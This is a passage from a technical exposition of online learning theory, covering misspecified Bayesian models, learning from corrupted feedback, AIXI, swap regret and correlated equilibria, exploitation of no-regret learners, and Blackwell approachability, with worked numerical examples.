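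Readers of Steinhardt's essay raised two objections. One was that a capable learner would notice the curve and try a quadratic. That works for this curve, but a learner much smaller than its world will always leave something out. The other was that the problem was the data, which may be too limited or too uniform to identify the hidden quantity. This is partly right, because a model in which A causes B and one in which B causes A can give every observation the same probability. In that case, no amount of passive data can distinguish them, even if one is true.

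Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones in which somebody intervenes. He admits that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since the learner typically doesn't observe the situations that didn't happen. A regret bound has the same limit, because it covers only the sequence that occurred.

### Forecasts that no single model would make

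In the coin example, the learner often announces numbers between 0.4 and 0.6, which neither model ever does. Its low regret depends on being allowed to make forecasts that neither model makes. A learner is *proper* if each of its forecasts must come from one of its models, and *improper* if it may make other forecasts, for example by averaging.

A proper learner must predict 0.4 or 0.6, and on a fair coin it loses 0.714 a round on average whichever it picks. Over 10,000 flips, the total loss of the model that turns out better is on average about 16 lower than the learner's, because one side comes up more often by chance. The proper learner's expected regret is therefore about 16, and it grows in proportion to √T. The Bayesian mixture avoids almost all of this regret by predicting close to ½ whenever heads and tails are nearly level.

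Marsden, Duchi and Valiant (2021), in *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, prove a similar difference for many standard models. They measure misspecification by γ, the largest gap between the probabilities that the true process and the nearest model give to any event, which is 0.1 for the coin. For a broad class of losses and models, a proper learner's worst-case regret is at least of order √(γT). Under a mixable loss, an improper learner that combines its models with the aggregating algorithm has regret of order d ln T, where d is the number of parameters, whatever process generates the data.

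One example is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability through an S-shaped curve. The average of two such curves generally lies outside the class, so a proper learner, which must forecast with a single curve from the class, can't use it. The proper learner has trouble when the model is very confident, because the loss then rises steeply if the forecast is wrong but has almost no curvature, so the data give little information about how confident to be. A small fraction of misleading cases is then enough to keep the learner at the slow rate. If R limits the size of the inputs and B the size of the weights, the slow rate can last until the number of observations reaches about exp(RB/2), which is about 485 million when RB = 40.

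Marsden and colleagues note that it may seem unfair to let the learner use mixtures when its competitors can't. They give an example in which the best single model has no predictive power while a mixture of two models has zero loss. But they also show that, under suitable conditions, when the data are independent draws from a fixed process, an improper learner's merged forecast converges to that of the best single model. Mixing protects the learner while its weight is spread over several models, but it doesn't make the learner search for better forecasts. In the coin example, the learner could forecast ½ in every round, but it moves away from ½ each time one side gets well ahead.

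### When the goal is not log loss

A learner can have excellent log loss and still predict badly by another measure. Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated this with a regression problem. For each data point they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around 0. On tails, they set both x and y to 0. The learner's models were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with noise of constant size. The flat line y = 0 was among them and had substantial prior weight. Only the noise assumption was wrong, since half of the points had no noise.

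After 100 points the Bayesian average was a curve that strayed far from 0, even though those easy points lie exactly on the right line. In a version with independent random inputs instead of powers of x, the learner's average squared error over roughly the first 100 points was about three times that of the best model. Ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well when the noise assumption was correct.

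For any single one of these models, low log loss implies low squared error. The learner escapes this link because it mixes many models:

1. At x = 0, the mixture of complicated curves forecasts a value close to 0 with a much smaller spread than the best single model. Half of the points are there, and on each the mixture gains a lot in log loss.
2. Elsewhere the average curve is wrong and the squared error is large, but the mixture loses less in log loss than it gains at 0.
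3. Its total log loss is therefore lower than that of the best model. After about 90 points, the lead was so large that the learner's own prior gave it a probability below e⁻³⁰.

The learner's regret under log loss was strongly negative, but its squared error was high. Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary Bayesian updating is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss.

For other goals, they recommend *generalised Bayes*, which raises each model's likelihood to a power η before multiplying it by the prior. The resulting weights are the same as Hedge's under log loss with learning rate η, so η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. In the polynomial example, η ≈ 0.4 brought the curve close to the right line.

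Grünwald and van Ommen's method for choosing η, SafeBayes, tests how well the learner would have done by drawing one model at random from the posterior in each round instead of mixing. In expectation, a randomly drawn model can't beat the best one. If random draws do well, the posterior must favour models that are good individually, and for those low log loss does imply low squared error. The gap between the losses from drawing and mixing is also a warning sign. In the two-coin example, the total gap is about 16 over 10,000 flips and grows like √T, whereas they prove that, under some conditions, a Bayesian learner expects it to grow much more slowly.

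They leave open whether real data often cause such failures. In one of their settings, ordinary Bayesian updating recovers on its own, but only with far more data than a correct model would need. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) finds that, with even moderately large samples, all values of η within a fixed positive range give nearly identical forecasts. These findings can both be right, because the polynomial example has only 100 data points for models of up to degree 50.

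The learning rate η still affects how certain the learner is about its parameters, even when it hardly changes the forecasts. In large samples, the width of the posterior is proportional to 1/√η. If η is four times too high, an interval that should contain the best parameter value 95% of the time contains it about 67% of the time. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) tested rates from a quarter to four times a calibrated value. Lower rates made the intervals too wide, and higher rates made them miss far too often. The paper also notes that the standard way of calibrating η, which resamples the data, can fail.

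Newer methods choose the learning rate η for a particular purpose, so the choice of η for a wrong model depends on how its answers will be used. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, gives a formula for η that tends to reduce the number of misses, and *On robust Bayesian causal inference* scores each η by how accurately it estimates a causal effect.

### Classes too large for any prior

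The bound −ln π(h) is useful only if h has positive prior probability. The learner can give every hypothesis positive probability if the class is finite or can be numbered in a list. In an uncountable class, such as one with a hypothesis for every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, all but a countable number must have probability zero. A useful bound is still possible for smooth families, such as the biases of a coin, because nearby hypotheses make similar forecasts.

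Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, gives an example of what can happen without that similarity. Each expert has its own sequence of 0s and 1s, in which, say, 11% of the symbols are 1s in the long run. The expert gives 1 a probability of 0.11 as long as the outcomes match its sequence, and after the first mismatch it predicts the symbol 2 forever.

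- On its own sequence, an expert loses about 0.347 nats a round. A forecaster that simply gives 1 a probability of 0.11 in every round does equally well. With a small adjustment for sequences that turn into endless 2s, its average regret against the whole class tends to zero.
- A Bayesian mixture pays twice. It loses the same 0.347 a round, and its weight also shrinks as experts drop out. About e^(0.347T) typical sequences of length T exist, so the experts that still match after T rounds have on average a share of about e^(−0.347T) of the prior. This adds another 0.347 a round.

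For every prior over the class, the mixture then loses an average of 0.693 per round over these sequences, the same as it would lose by treating every symbol as a fair coin toss. Ryabko argues that any other way of combining these experts also fails, unless it ignores them. Nobody has a general test for whether combining the members of a large class can achieve low regret.

Ryabko advises making the class large enough to include the true process, even if the loss then never shrinks to zero. For any class that contains the truth, some Bayesian mixture of countably many members has an expected log loss within order ln T of any other predictor's. For example, the class might contain all sequences made of segments, with fixed probabilities inside each segment and arbitrary changes between them. A predictor can then learn each segment's probabilities but can't foresee the changes.

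This seems to conflict with the argument that a learner inside its world can't hold an exact model of it. Ryabko responds by letting the unknown parts of the process be arbitrary, so the learner needs no detailed model of them, but this weakens the guarantee. A class that leaves everything arbitrary certainly contains the truth, but on that class a learner can't guarantee better forecasts than coin tosses. The theorem also proves only that a good prior exists, and finding it is a separate problem.

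### When the reported losses are wrong

So far we have assumed that the learner's feedback is accurate, even though its models are wrong. *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts* (Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees false losses but is scored on the true ones. For each expert, the reported and true losses may differ by at most C in total. In the simplest version, one expert's true loss is always zero.

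Even then, the learner can't avoid a loss of order C ln N. With 1,024 experts and C = 10, an adversary can proceed as follows:

1. It divides the game into ten phases of ten rounds each.
2. In each phase, it picks a random half of the remaining experts and makes them lose 1 in every round, but reports a loss of 0 for all the remaining experts.
3. In the next phase it reports the losses of the experts it has dropped, and repeats the trick on those still left.

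In each round the learner has at best an even chance of picking a good expert, so its expected total loss is at least 50, while one expert loses nothing. Each expert's reports are false in only one phase, so the adversary stays within its limit.

Hedge achieves this rate with η = 1/C, which requires knowing C. With a constant η that does not depend on C, its reported loss is of order C + ln N, but its true loss can be of order C²/ln N. Hedge may therefore have low regret on the reports but a large true loss.

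Sima and colleagues prove that if the learner doesn't know C and adjusts η gradually as the reported losses come in, it can suffer a true loss of order C^β for any β below 1.5, whatever schedule it uses. An adversary can use the early reports to create a ranking of the experts that the learner keeps trusting. Doubling the estimate of C and restarting from equal weights gives a smaller loss, of order C ln C ln N. Restarting discards past records, which is wasteful when feedback is accurate, but here some of the records are false. In simulations with 16 to 4,096 experts, the loss grew roughly as C^1.03 with restarts and as C^1.44 with a gradually adjusted η.

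If no expert is perfect and the best has a true loss of L*, Hedge's regret is of order √(C(C + L*) ln N) + C ln N when the learner knows C and L*. For a fixed C, average regret still tends to zero.

### From prediction to action

A learner that chooses actions needs to forecast what would follow each one, but it can check only the forecasts for the action it takes. A bound on prediction error therefore gives little assurance that the learner acts well.

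The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives shorter programs more prior weight, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it. AIXI is a very strong predictor, since its total log loss is at most about 693 nats higher than that of any rival whose program is 1,000 bits long. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that AIXI only has to assume that its competitors are computable, not that the world is. But this applies to its predictions, and they write that nobody knows whether AIXI *acts* well without realizability, because the existing results about its actions all assume it.

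One of those results is true almost by definition. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's prior weights, though other agents do better in some of them. A stronger conjecture was that AIXI eventually acts optimally in any computable environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this is false for some priors. For instance, if the prior gives most of its weight to environments in which every action but one ends all reward forever, AIXI always takes the safe action, predicts its results accurately, and never finds out that the other actions are better in the true environment. AIXI fails here even though its model class includes the true environment, with positive prior weight.

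Thompson sampling avoids this failure. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again, so it sometimes tries actions that look bad on average. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, 2016) proves that such an agent's performance approaches the optimum if the true environment belongs to a given countable class. Its regret grows more slowly than T only if the agent can also recover from mistakes, which excludes environments with traps.

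Realizability is harder to achieve when the environment contains other learners, because each agent's class has to include the others' behaviour. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class that contains all computable policies and the policies of Bayesian agents that reason about that same class. Agents that use Thompson sampling over this class converge to a near-equilibrium, in which none could gain much by changing its policy alone. Agents that instead maximize expected reward may still never act optimally.

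An agent's class of hypotheses can also leave out the agent itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with everything else it observes. Choosing those actions takes a harder computation than any in its class of hypotheses, so the agent has no model of the process that generates its history, even if the rest of the world is computable.

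## Which changes to its past actions should a learner be compared with?

External regret compares a learner with one that makes the same choice in every round. A learner can do well in this comparison and still repeat a mistake that is obvious from its record. Blum and Mansour give the example of an investor who realises that every time they bought IBM, they should have bought Microsoft instead. This change affects only the IBM purchases, so it isn't the same as buying one stock in every round.

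A change of this kind is a replacement rule. For each action, the rule names the action that should have taken its place. To measure regret against a rule, we keep the losses in every round as they were and work out how much the learner would have saved by following the rule. Three kinds of regret differ only in which rules they allow. With N actions:

- External regret allows N rules. Each one replaces every action with the same fixed action.
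- Internal regret allows N(N − 1) rules. Each one replaces a single action i with another action j, wherever i occurred, and changes nothing else.
- Swap regret allows all N^N ways of assigning a replacement to each action, including leaving it alone.

With ten actions, these are 10, 90 and 10 billion rules. The best swap rule can be found one action at a time, because the choice of replacement for one action doesn't affect the others. If the learner plays action i with probability p(i,t) in round t, then

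swap regret = Σ over i of [max over j of Σ over t of p(i,t) × (loss(i,t) − loss(j,t))].

Internal regret is the largest reduction in total loss the learner could have achieved by replacing one action i with another action j every time it played i. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each of the N actions, so it is at most N times internal regret. It is also at least as large as both internal and external regret, because its replacement rules include theirs.

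### A record with no external regret

In this invented record, a learner chooses among three actions for six rounds.

| Round | Action played | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 (learner) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The learner lost 3. Always playing A, always playing B or always playing C would also have lost 3, so the external regret is 0. Replacing A with B would have saved 1, as would replacing B with C or C with A. No other single replacement would have saved anything, so the internal regret is 1. Making all three replacements together would have saved the entire loss of 3, so the swap regret is 3. If the pattern repeats 1,000 times, the external regret is still 0, but the swap regret is 3,000 over 6,000 rounds.

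Such a record needs at least three actions. With only two, A and B, replacing every A with B is the same as always playing B, so external regret already covers each single replacement. The only other rule makes both replacements at once, and it saves the sum of what they save separately. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, use this argument to show that with two actions, every no-regret learner also has low swap regret.

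*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) traces swap regret to weather forecasting, in Foster and Vohra's work on calibration. Suppose a forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain on half of all days and 40% on the other half. It rains on 80% of the 60% days and 20% of the 40% days. Under squared loss, the forecaster loses 0.20 a day on average, while the best constant forecast, 50%, loses 0.25, so the external regret is negative. But replacing every 60% forecast with 80%, and every 40% forecast with 20%, would have reduced the average loss to 0.16. The swap regret is therefore 0.04 a day, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast.

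Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration*, show that a forecaster's squared calibration error equals its swap regret if the actions are all the forecasts from 0 to 1. A learner with low swap regret over its forecasts is therefore calibrated, even if it has no true model. Low regret against a set of wrong models does not guarantee calibration, as the example of the fair coin with two wrong models showed.

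### What happens when all the players learn

The kind of regret also matters when several learners play a game against each other. Suppose they have played the same game T times, and a mediator picks one of those rounds at random and privately tells each player the action it took in that round.

- The record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing the mediator, given that the others follow their instructions.
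- It is a correlated equilibrium if no player would gain even by hearing its instruction first and then replacing it by any rule.

A player's average gain from a rule in this imaginary situation is the player's regret against that rule divided by T. If every player's swap regret is at most R, no player can gain more than R/T on average by disobeying the mediator, so the record is close to a correlated equilibrium. Low external regret for every player gives only a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that the converse is also true, so a record is an equilibrium of either kind exactly when no player has the corresponding regret.

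Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and a tie pays −6 to both players. Suppose the first player chose scissors and the second paper in half the rounds, and they chose the reverse in the other half. Each player averages 0. Always playing rock would also average 0, and always playing paper or scissors would do much worse because of the ties, so the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But whenever a player chose paper, the other chose scissors, so rock would have won. The record is therefore not a correlated equilibrium, and each player has a swap regret of 1 per round.

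Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that players reach correlated equilibrium if each best-responds to calibrated forecasts of the others' moves. In 2000 Hart and Mas-Colell found a simpler procedure, in which a player switches from its last action to another with a probability proportional to its regret for not having made that switch in the past. In both cases the players only need to know their own payoffs and the history of play, and they can coordinate through that shared history instead of a mediator.

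These equilibria are weaker than a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently of each other. Hartline argues against expecting simple learners to reach a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game, because under standard assumptions no algorithm can compute one efficiently in every two-player game. The distinction disappears in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such a game, a player with external regret R over T rounds loses on average at most R/T more per round than it would with the best possible strategy for the game.

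In some games, low external regret doesn't by itself stop a learner from using plainly bad actions, as Blum and Mansour point out, although Hedge-style algorithms do avoid them. Low swap regret limits how often a learner can use such actions. Suppose one action always loses at least 0.1 more than another, whatever the other players do. Replacing the worse action with the better one would save at least 0.1 each time, so a learner with a swap regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds plays the worse action at most 10% of the time.

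### Turning one kind of regret into the other

Blum and Mansour found a way to build a learner with low swap regret out of any algorithm with low external regret. The learner runs N copies of the algorithm, one for each action. Copy i is responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays action i, and has to find out whether some other action would have been better in those rounds. Each round has three steps:

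1. Each copy i recommends a probability q(i,j) for every action j.
2. The learner chooses its own probabilities p so that p(j) = Σ over i of p(i) q(i,j) for every action j.
3. When it sees the losses, the learner multiplies them by p(i) and passes them to copy i.

The probabilities p in step 2 are a stationary distribution of the Markov chain that moves from action i to action j with probability q(i,j). A stationary distribution always exists, and the learner can find one by solving linear equations. Drawing an action from p therefore gives the same distribution over actions as picking copy i with probability p(i) and following its recommendation.

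For example, suppose that copy A recommends A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, and copy B recommends A with 0.1 and B with 0.9. The learner then plays A with probability 0.25 and B with 0.75. If A loses 1 and B loses 0.2, the learner's expected loss is 0.40. Copy A receives losses of 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B, so its recommendation loses 0.19. Copy B receives 0.75 for A and 0.15 for B, so its recommendation loses 0.21. The copies' losses add up to 0.40, the learner's expected loss.

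The proof relies on this equality. On the losses it receives, copy i's total loss exceeds that of any fixed action j by at most its external regret R. Action j's total on those losses is what the learner would have lost by playing j each time it played i. Summing over all N copies shows that the learner's loss is at most its loss under any replacement rule plus NR, so its swap regret is at most NR.

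With Hedge, this would be N√((T/2) ln N), but the copies share the losses between them, so the sum overstates the regret. Lu, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Sparsity-Based Interpolation of External, Internal and Swap Regret*, describe the method as an efficient way of running multiplicative weights on every replacement rule at once. Suppose that all the copies run Hedge with the same learning rate. A replacement rule's total loss is a sum with one term for each action it replaces, so its Hedge weight is a product of N factors, and each copy keeps track of one factor. The N copies therefore do the work of a single Hedge algorithm with N^N experts. Since the logarithm of N^N is N ln N, Hedge's bound becomes

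swap regret ≤ √((T/2) N ln N).

With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound on swap regret is 339, compared with 107 for external regret and 1,073 from adding up the copies' separate bounds. The learner needs N² = 100 weights instead of 10 billion. Blackwell's approachability theorem gives another way to achieve low swap regret.

When there are many actions, the extra factor of √N means the learner needs many more rounds. With 1,000 actions, Hedge needs about 345 rounds to guarantee an average external regret of 0.1. The combined learner needs about 345,000 to guarantee an average swap regret of 0.1.

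### Very many actions

Some problems have a huge number of actions. If an action is a complete plan for a card game, it specifies a move for every situation the player might face, and even 100 situations with two options each give 2^100 plans, or about 10^30. Internal regret is almost uninformative here. With N plans, a learner that gives each the same probability has an average internal regret of at most 1/N, because replacing one plan changes only a tiny part of what the learner does. Swap regret remains meaningful, but the combined learner would need more rounds than there are plans to guarantee that it is small.

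Blum and Mansour asked whether a learner could do better, and in 2023 two groups independently found that it could. Peng and Rubinstein ran several copies of multiplicative weights at different speeds. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, proved a similar result for any algorithm with low external regret. Both methods need about (ln N)^(1/ε) rounds to reach an average swap regret of ε, up to constants in the exponent and factors that depend on ε.

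TreeSwap, the method of Dagan and colleagues, takes an algorithm that achieves an average external regret of δ after M rounds and runs d copies of it for M^d rounds. The first copy updates its recommendation every round, the second every M rounds, the third every M² rounds, and so on. Each copy learns from the average losses since its last update and restarts after M updates. The learner plays the average of the d recommendations.

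To see why this works, divide the game into equal blocks and let C(k) be the average loss of someone who knows the best action for each block. At k = 0, a single block covers the whole game. Each increase of k by one splits every block into M smaller ones, until at k = d each block is a single round.

1. The copy at level k starts afresh at the beginning of each level-k block, so its average loss is at most C(k) + δ.
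2. The copy keeps the same recommendation throughout each smaller block at level k + 1. No replacement rule can therefore reduce its average loss below C(k + 1).
3. Its average swap regret is at most C(k) − C(k + 1) + δ. When we average this over the d copies, all the values of C cancel except the first and last, which leaves (C(0) − C(d))/d + δ.
4. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the average swap regret is at most 1/d + δ.

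The number of actions affects only M, which grows with ln N. But every increase in accuracy requires more levels, and each level multiplies the length of the game by M. With Hedge as the underlying algorithm, the two methods need roughly these numbers of rounds:

| Actions | Average swap regret | Blum–Mansour | TreeSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 14,000 | 2 million |
| 2^100 | 0.5 | 2 × 10^32 | 2 billion |
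| 2^100 | 0.1 | 4 × 10^33 | 10^61 |

TreeSwap is therefore an improvement only when there are very many actions and a rough guarantee is enough. The improvement also requires calculating regret from the learner's probabilities. If regret is calculated from the actions the learner draws, the number of rounds must grow in proportion to N.

### Why accuracy is expensive

Peng and Rubinstein prove that when there are enough actions, an oblivious adversary can force any learner to have swap regret of order T/ln T over T rounds. The average regret per round then falls no faster than 1/ln T, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of rounds.

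Dagan and colleagues construct a similar adversary from a binary tree with one leaf for each round. The nodes of the tree are the actions. In round t, the adversary takes the path from the root to leaf t and picks one node on it at random, with deeper nodes more likely. That action gains 1 and all the others gain nothing. The learner then has no good option:

- A node that isn't on the path gains nothing.
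- A leaf is on the path for only one round, and in that round the adversary has probably picked another node, which would have been a better choice.
- Any other node on the path is slightly less likely to gain than the child below it.

A learner could try to cancel the regret for playing a node higher up. The path visits the node's left child first and the right child later, so the learner can keep playing the parent during the later visit, when the left child gains nothing. To prevent this, the adversary gives each node two interchangeable actions and, halfway through the node's time on the path, tosses a coin to decide whether to switch to the second. After a switch, the first action never gains again. The learner can't know in advance whether the switch will happen, and in many cases replacing the parent with its left child still looks better at the end of the game.

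This adversary can use any pattern of gains, but swap regret can also be hard to reduce in games with more structure. In a game played over a tree, such as poker, the number of plans is exponential in the size of the tree, but the plans share most of their moves. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that in some of these games with m nodes, any learner needs at least exp(c × min(m^(1/14), ε^(−1/6))) rounds to reach an average swap regret of ε, where c is a constant. This is true even if the adversary is oblivious and the learner has unlimited computing power. TreeSwap still takes a number of rounds polynomial in m for any fixed ε, but no learner can have a bound that is polynomial in both m and 1/ε.

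*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, November 2026) combines this theorem with results about finding correlated equilibria by any method, not only by learning. In some two-player games where each player chooses a point in a high-dimensional cube, finding an accurate correlated equilibrium that can be written as a list of action pairs of manageable length is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The paper leaves the question open for games played over trees, so an efficient method may exist for those games, but it can't consist of players who each minimize their own swap regret.

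### Simpler rules and simpler actions

The lower bounds concern the hardest replacement rules, and a learner can have a better guarantee against simpler ones. Lu and colleagues designed a single algorithm whose regret depends on the rule. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret against any rule is at most √T times the smaller of two numbers:

- √(N − u + 1), where u is the largest number of actions to which the rule assigns the same replacement;
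- √(N − s), where s is the number of actions that the rule leaves alone.

With 100 actions, the multiplier is 1 for a rule that always plays the same action (u = 100) and for a rule that replaces one action with another (s = 99). It is about 3.2 for a rule that changes ten actions and 10 for the most complicated rules. The learner therefore doesn't have to choose between external, internal and swap regret in advance.

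Like Blum and Mansour, Lu and colleagues have the learner pick a replacement rule in each round, written as a matrix, and play probabilities that the rule leaves unchanged. The learner's regret against any other rule then equals the external regret of its choice of matrices. They describe the matrices with wavelets, which separate broad patterns from local detail, so that simple rules need only a few numbers.

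Structure in the actions can help too. Fishelson and colleagues consider games in which each action is a point in d dimensions and the payoff is the inner product of the two players' points. The swap regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+3)), again up to logarithmic factors, however many actions there are. In two dimensions this is T^0.6, but in ten it is about T^0.85, so the average regret per round falls very slowly.

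When actions are numbers between 0 and 1 and the loss is convex, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) achieves swap regret of order √T ln T, down from about T^(2/3) before. The difficulty is deciding how finely to round the learner's choices. Coarse rounding may exclude the best number, but with fine rounding the learner plays each number only a few times, so some replacement looks good afterwards by luck. The paper's algorithm uses several levels of rounding at once and picks one according to how uncertain the next loss is.

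Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, assume that an unknown group of r actions always does better than the rest by some margin, as grammatical sentences might do better than random strings of words. Their learner finds enough of the group by repeatedly adding the best replacement for each action it already uses. Its swap regret is of order √(T r³ ln r), which doesn't depend on N. If no such group exists, the learner still has low external regret.

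### Exploiting a no-regret learner

A learner with low external regret can be predictable, and an opponent who knows its method can take advantage of it. Deng and colleagues give a game in which the opponent chooses between two moves and the learner has three. This is a version of it, with the learner's payoff first and the opponent's second:

| Opponent's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
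|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

First suppose the opponent announces how often it will play each move and the learner picks its best reply. The most the opponent can earn this way is its Stackelberg value. The opponent profits only if the learner plays Right and the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time. But if the opponent plays Bottom that often, the learner's best reply is Middle, so the opponent's Stackelberg value is 0.

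Against Hedge, the opponent can earn much more. Suppose the game has a million rounds.

1. The opponent plays Top for the first 500,000 rounds. The learner soon settles on Left. By the end, Left would have earned a total of 50,000, Right 0 and Middle −500,000. The opponent earns about nothing.
2. The opponent switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 a round, and after 50,000 rounds its total has fallen to 0. The learner moves to Right.
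3. For the remaining 450,000 rounds, the learner plays Right and the opponent earns 2 a round. Middle would earn the learner 1 a round, but its total stays below 0 until the very end because of its losses in the first half.

The opponent earns about 900,000, ignoring the short periods in which the learner is switching actions. The learner earns about 0, which is also about what it would have earned by playing only Middle or only Right for the whole game. Its external regret is therefore close to zero. Its swap regret is about 450,000, because it would have earned that much more by playing Middle every time it played Right.

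Deng and colleagues prove that this strategy works against any learner that rarely plays an action whose past total is far behind the best action's. Hedge and follow-the-leader with added noise are both such learners. The result extends work on auctions by Braverman and colleagues, in which a seller earns more from a buyer who uses such an algorithm than the best single auction would bring in.

A learner with low swap regret can't be exploited in this way. Low swap regret means that each action the learner plays often is nearly a best reply to the mix of moves the opponent made in the rounds where the learner played that action. In those rounds, the opponent therefore earns on average little more than its Stackelberg value. It follows that the opponent's average over the whole game can exceed that value only by an amount that shrinks to zero. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024)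 points out that, in the long run, the opponent can do no better than to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round.

Low external regret is enough protection if the learner has only two actions or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. If none of the learner's actions is redundant, an opponent can secure nearly its Stackelberg value against any single no-regret learner by playing its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best reply. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that this can fail against two or more learners, because they may settle into a correlated equilibrium that is worse for the opponent than the Nash equilibria on which its Stackelberg value is based.

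Swap regret still treats the opponent's moves as fixed. In the example, it counts 450,000 that the learner could have earned by playing Middle against Bottom. But the opponent would have lost 2 a round by playing Bottom against Middle, which would have given it a strong reason to stop once it saw the learner play Middle. The learner could therefore probably not have earned most of that amount. Policy regret takes such reactions into account.

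## What can be guaranteed when payoffs have several components?

Regret reduces a learner's performance to a single number, but many agents have several goals, and success at one doesn't always make up for failure at another. In 1956 David Blackwell studied repeated games in which the player receives a list of numbers, or vector, in each round. The player tries to bring its average payoff vector into a target set, whatever the opponent does. Regret is a special case, because a learner's regrets against several alternatives also form a vector.

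### Why one round is not enough

In this invented example, a repair crew works in one of two towns each day. Every day, bad weather halves the output in one of them, and the crew has to choose where to work before it knows which. The table gives the repairs completed in each town.

| | Weather favours A | Weather favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Crew works in A | 1 in A, 0 in B | ½ in A, 0 in B |
| Crew works in B | 0 in A, ½ in B | 0 in A, 1 in B |

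The crew wants to average at least 1/3 in each town. If it goes to A with a fixed probability p, then depending on the weather, A's expected repairs can fall to p/2 or B's to (1 − p)/2. The most the crew can guarantee in both towns is therefore 1/4, which it achieves by tossing a fair coin to choose the town. But if the crew knew that the weather favoured A with probability q, it could go to A with probability (2 − q)/3. Its expected repairs in each town would then be (1 + q)(2 − q)/6, which is never below 1/3.

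When the payoff is a single number, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that whatever the player could secure after hearing the opponent's probabilities, it can also secure without hearing them. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a simple example in which this fails for vector payoffs. The player and the opponent each choose a number between 0 and 1, the payoff is the pair of numbers, and the target is the set of pairs whose two numbers are equal. A player who knew the opponent's number could reach the target by matching it, but no single choice matches every number.

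Over many rounds, the player can nearly match the opponent's average by copying the opponent's previous number each time. The two totals then differ only by the player's first number minus the opponent's last, so the averages differ by at most 1/T. Blackwell proved that repetition helps in this way in general. A target set is approachable if the player has a strategy that drives the distance between the average payoff and the set to zero, whatever the opponent does.

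### Blackwell's condition

A half-space is everything on one side of a line in two dimensions, or of a plane in three. Blackwell proved that a closed convex target is approachable exactly when, for every half-space containing it, the player has a mixed action that keeps the expected payoff in that half-space whatever the opponent does.

Checking every half-space would be tedious, but there is an equivalent test. For every mixed action the opponent could announce, the player must have a reply that puts the expected payoff in the target. Abernethy and colleagues prove the equivalence in two steps:

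1. Suppose the player always has such a reply. To stay inside a half-space, the payoff's component in one direction must not exceed some limit. This component is a single number, so the minimax theorem applies, and the player can respect the limit without hearing the opponent's probabilities.
2. Suppose that for some mixed action of the opponent, the player has no such reply. The expected payoffs the player can get against this action form a convex set that doesn't touch the target. Some half-space therefore contains the target and none of these payoffs, so the player can't force its payoff into that half-space.

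In the second case, the opponent can keep the average away from the target by repeating the action in every round. The crew passes the test for a target of 1/3 in each town because it has a good enough reply to every q.

### The projection strategy

Blackwell's proof gives the player a strategy. In each round:

1. Compute the average payoff so far, A. If A is in the target, play anything.
2. Otherwise, find P, the point of the target closest to A.
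3. Draw the line through P at right angles to the segment from A to P. The target lies entirely on the far side of this line from A.
4. Play a mixed action that keeps the expected payoff on the target's side, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell's condition guarantees that one exists.

These steps give the crew the following rule. Each town's shortfall is how far its average is below 1/3, or zero if it isn't below. If one town's shortfall is more than twice the other's, the crew goes to that town. Otherwise it tosses a fair coin. If the weather always favours B, the crew goes to A on about two-thirds of the days, which gives each town an average of about 1/3.

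To see how fast the average approaches the target, let d(t) be its distance from the target after t rounds, f the payoff in round t, and D the largest possible distance between a payoff and P.

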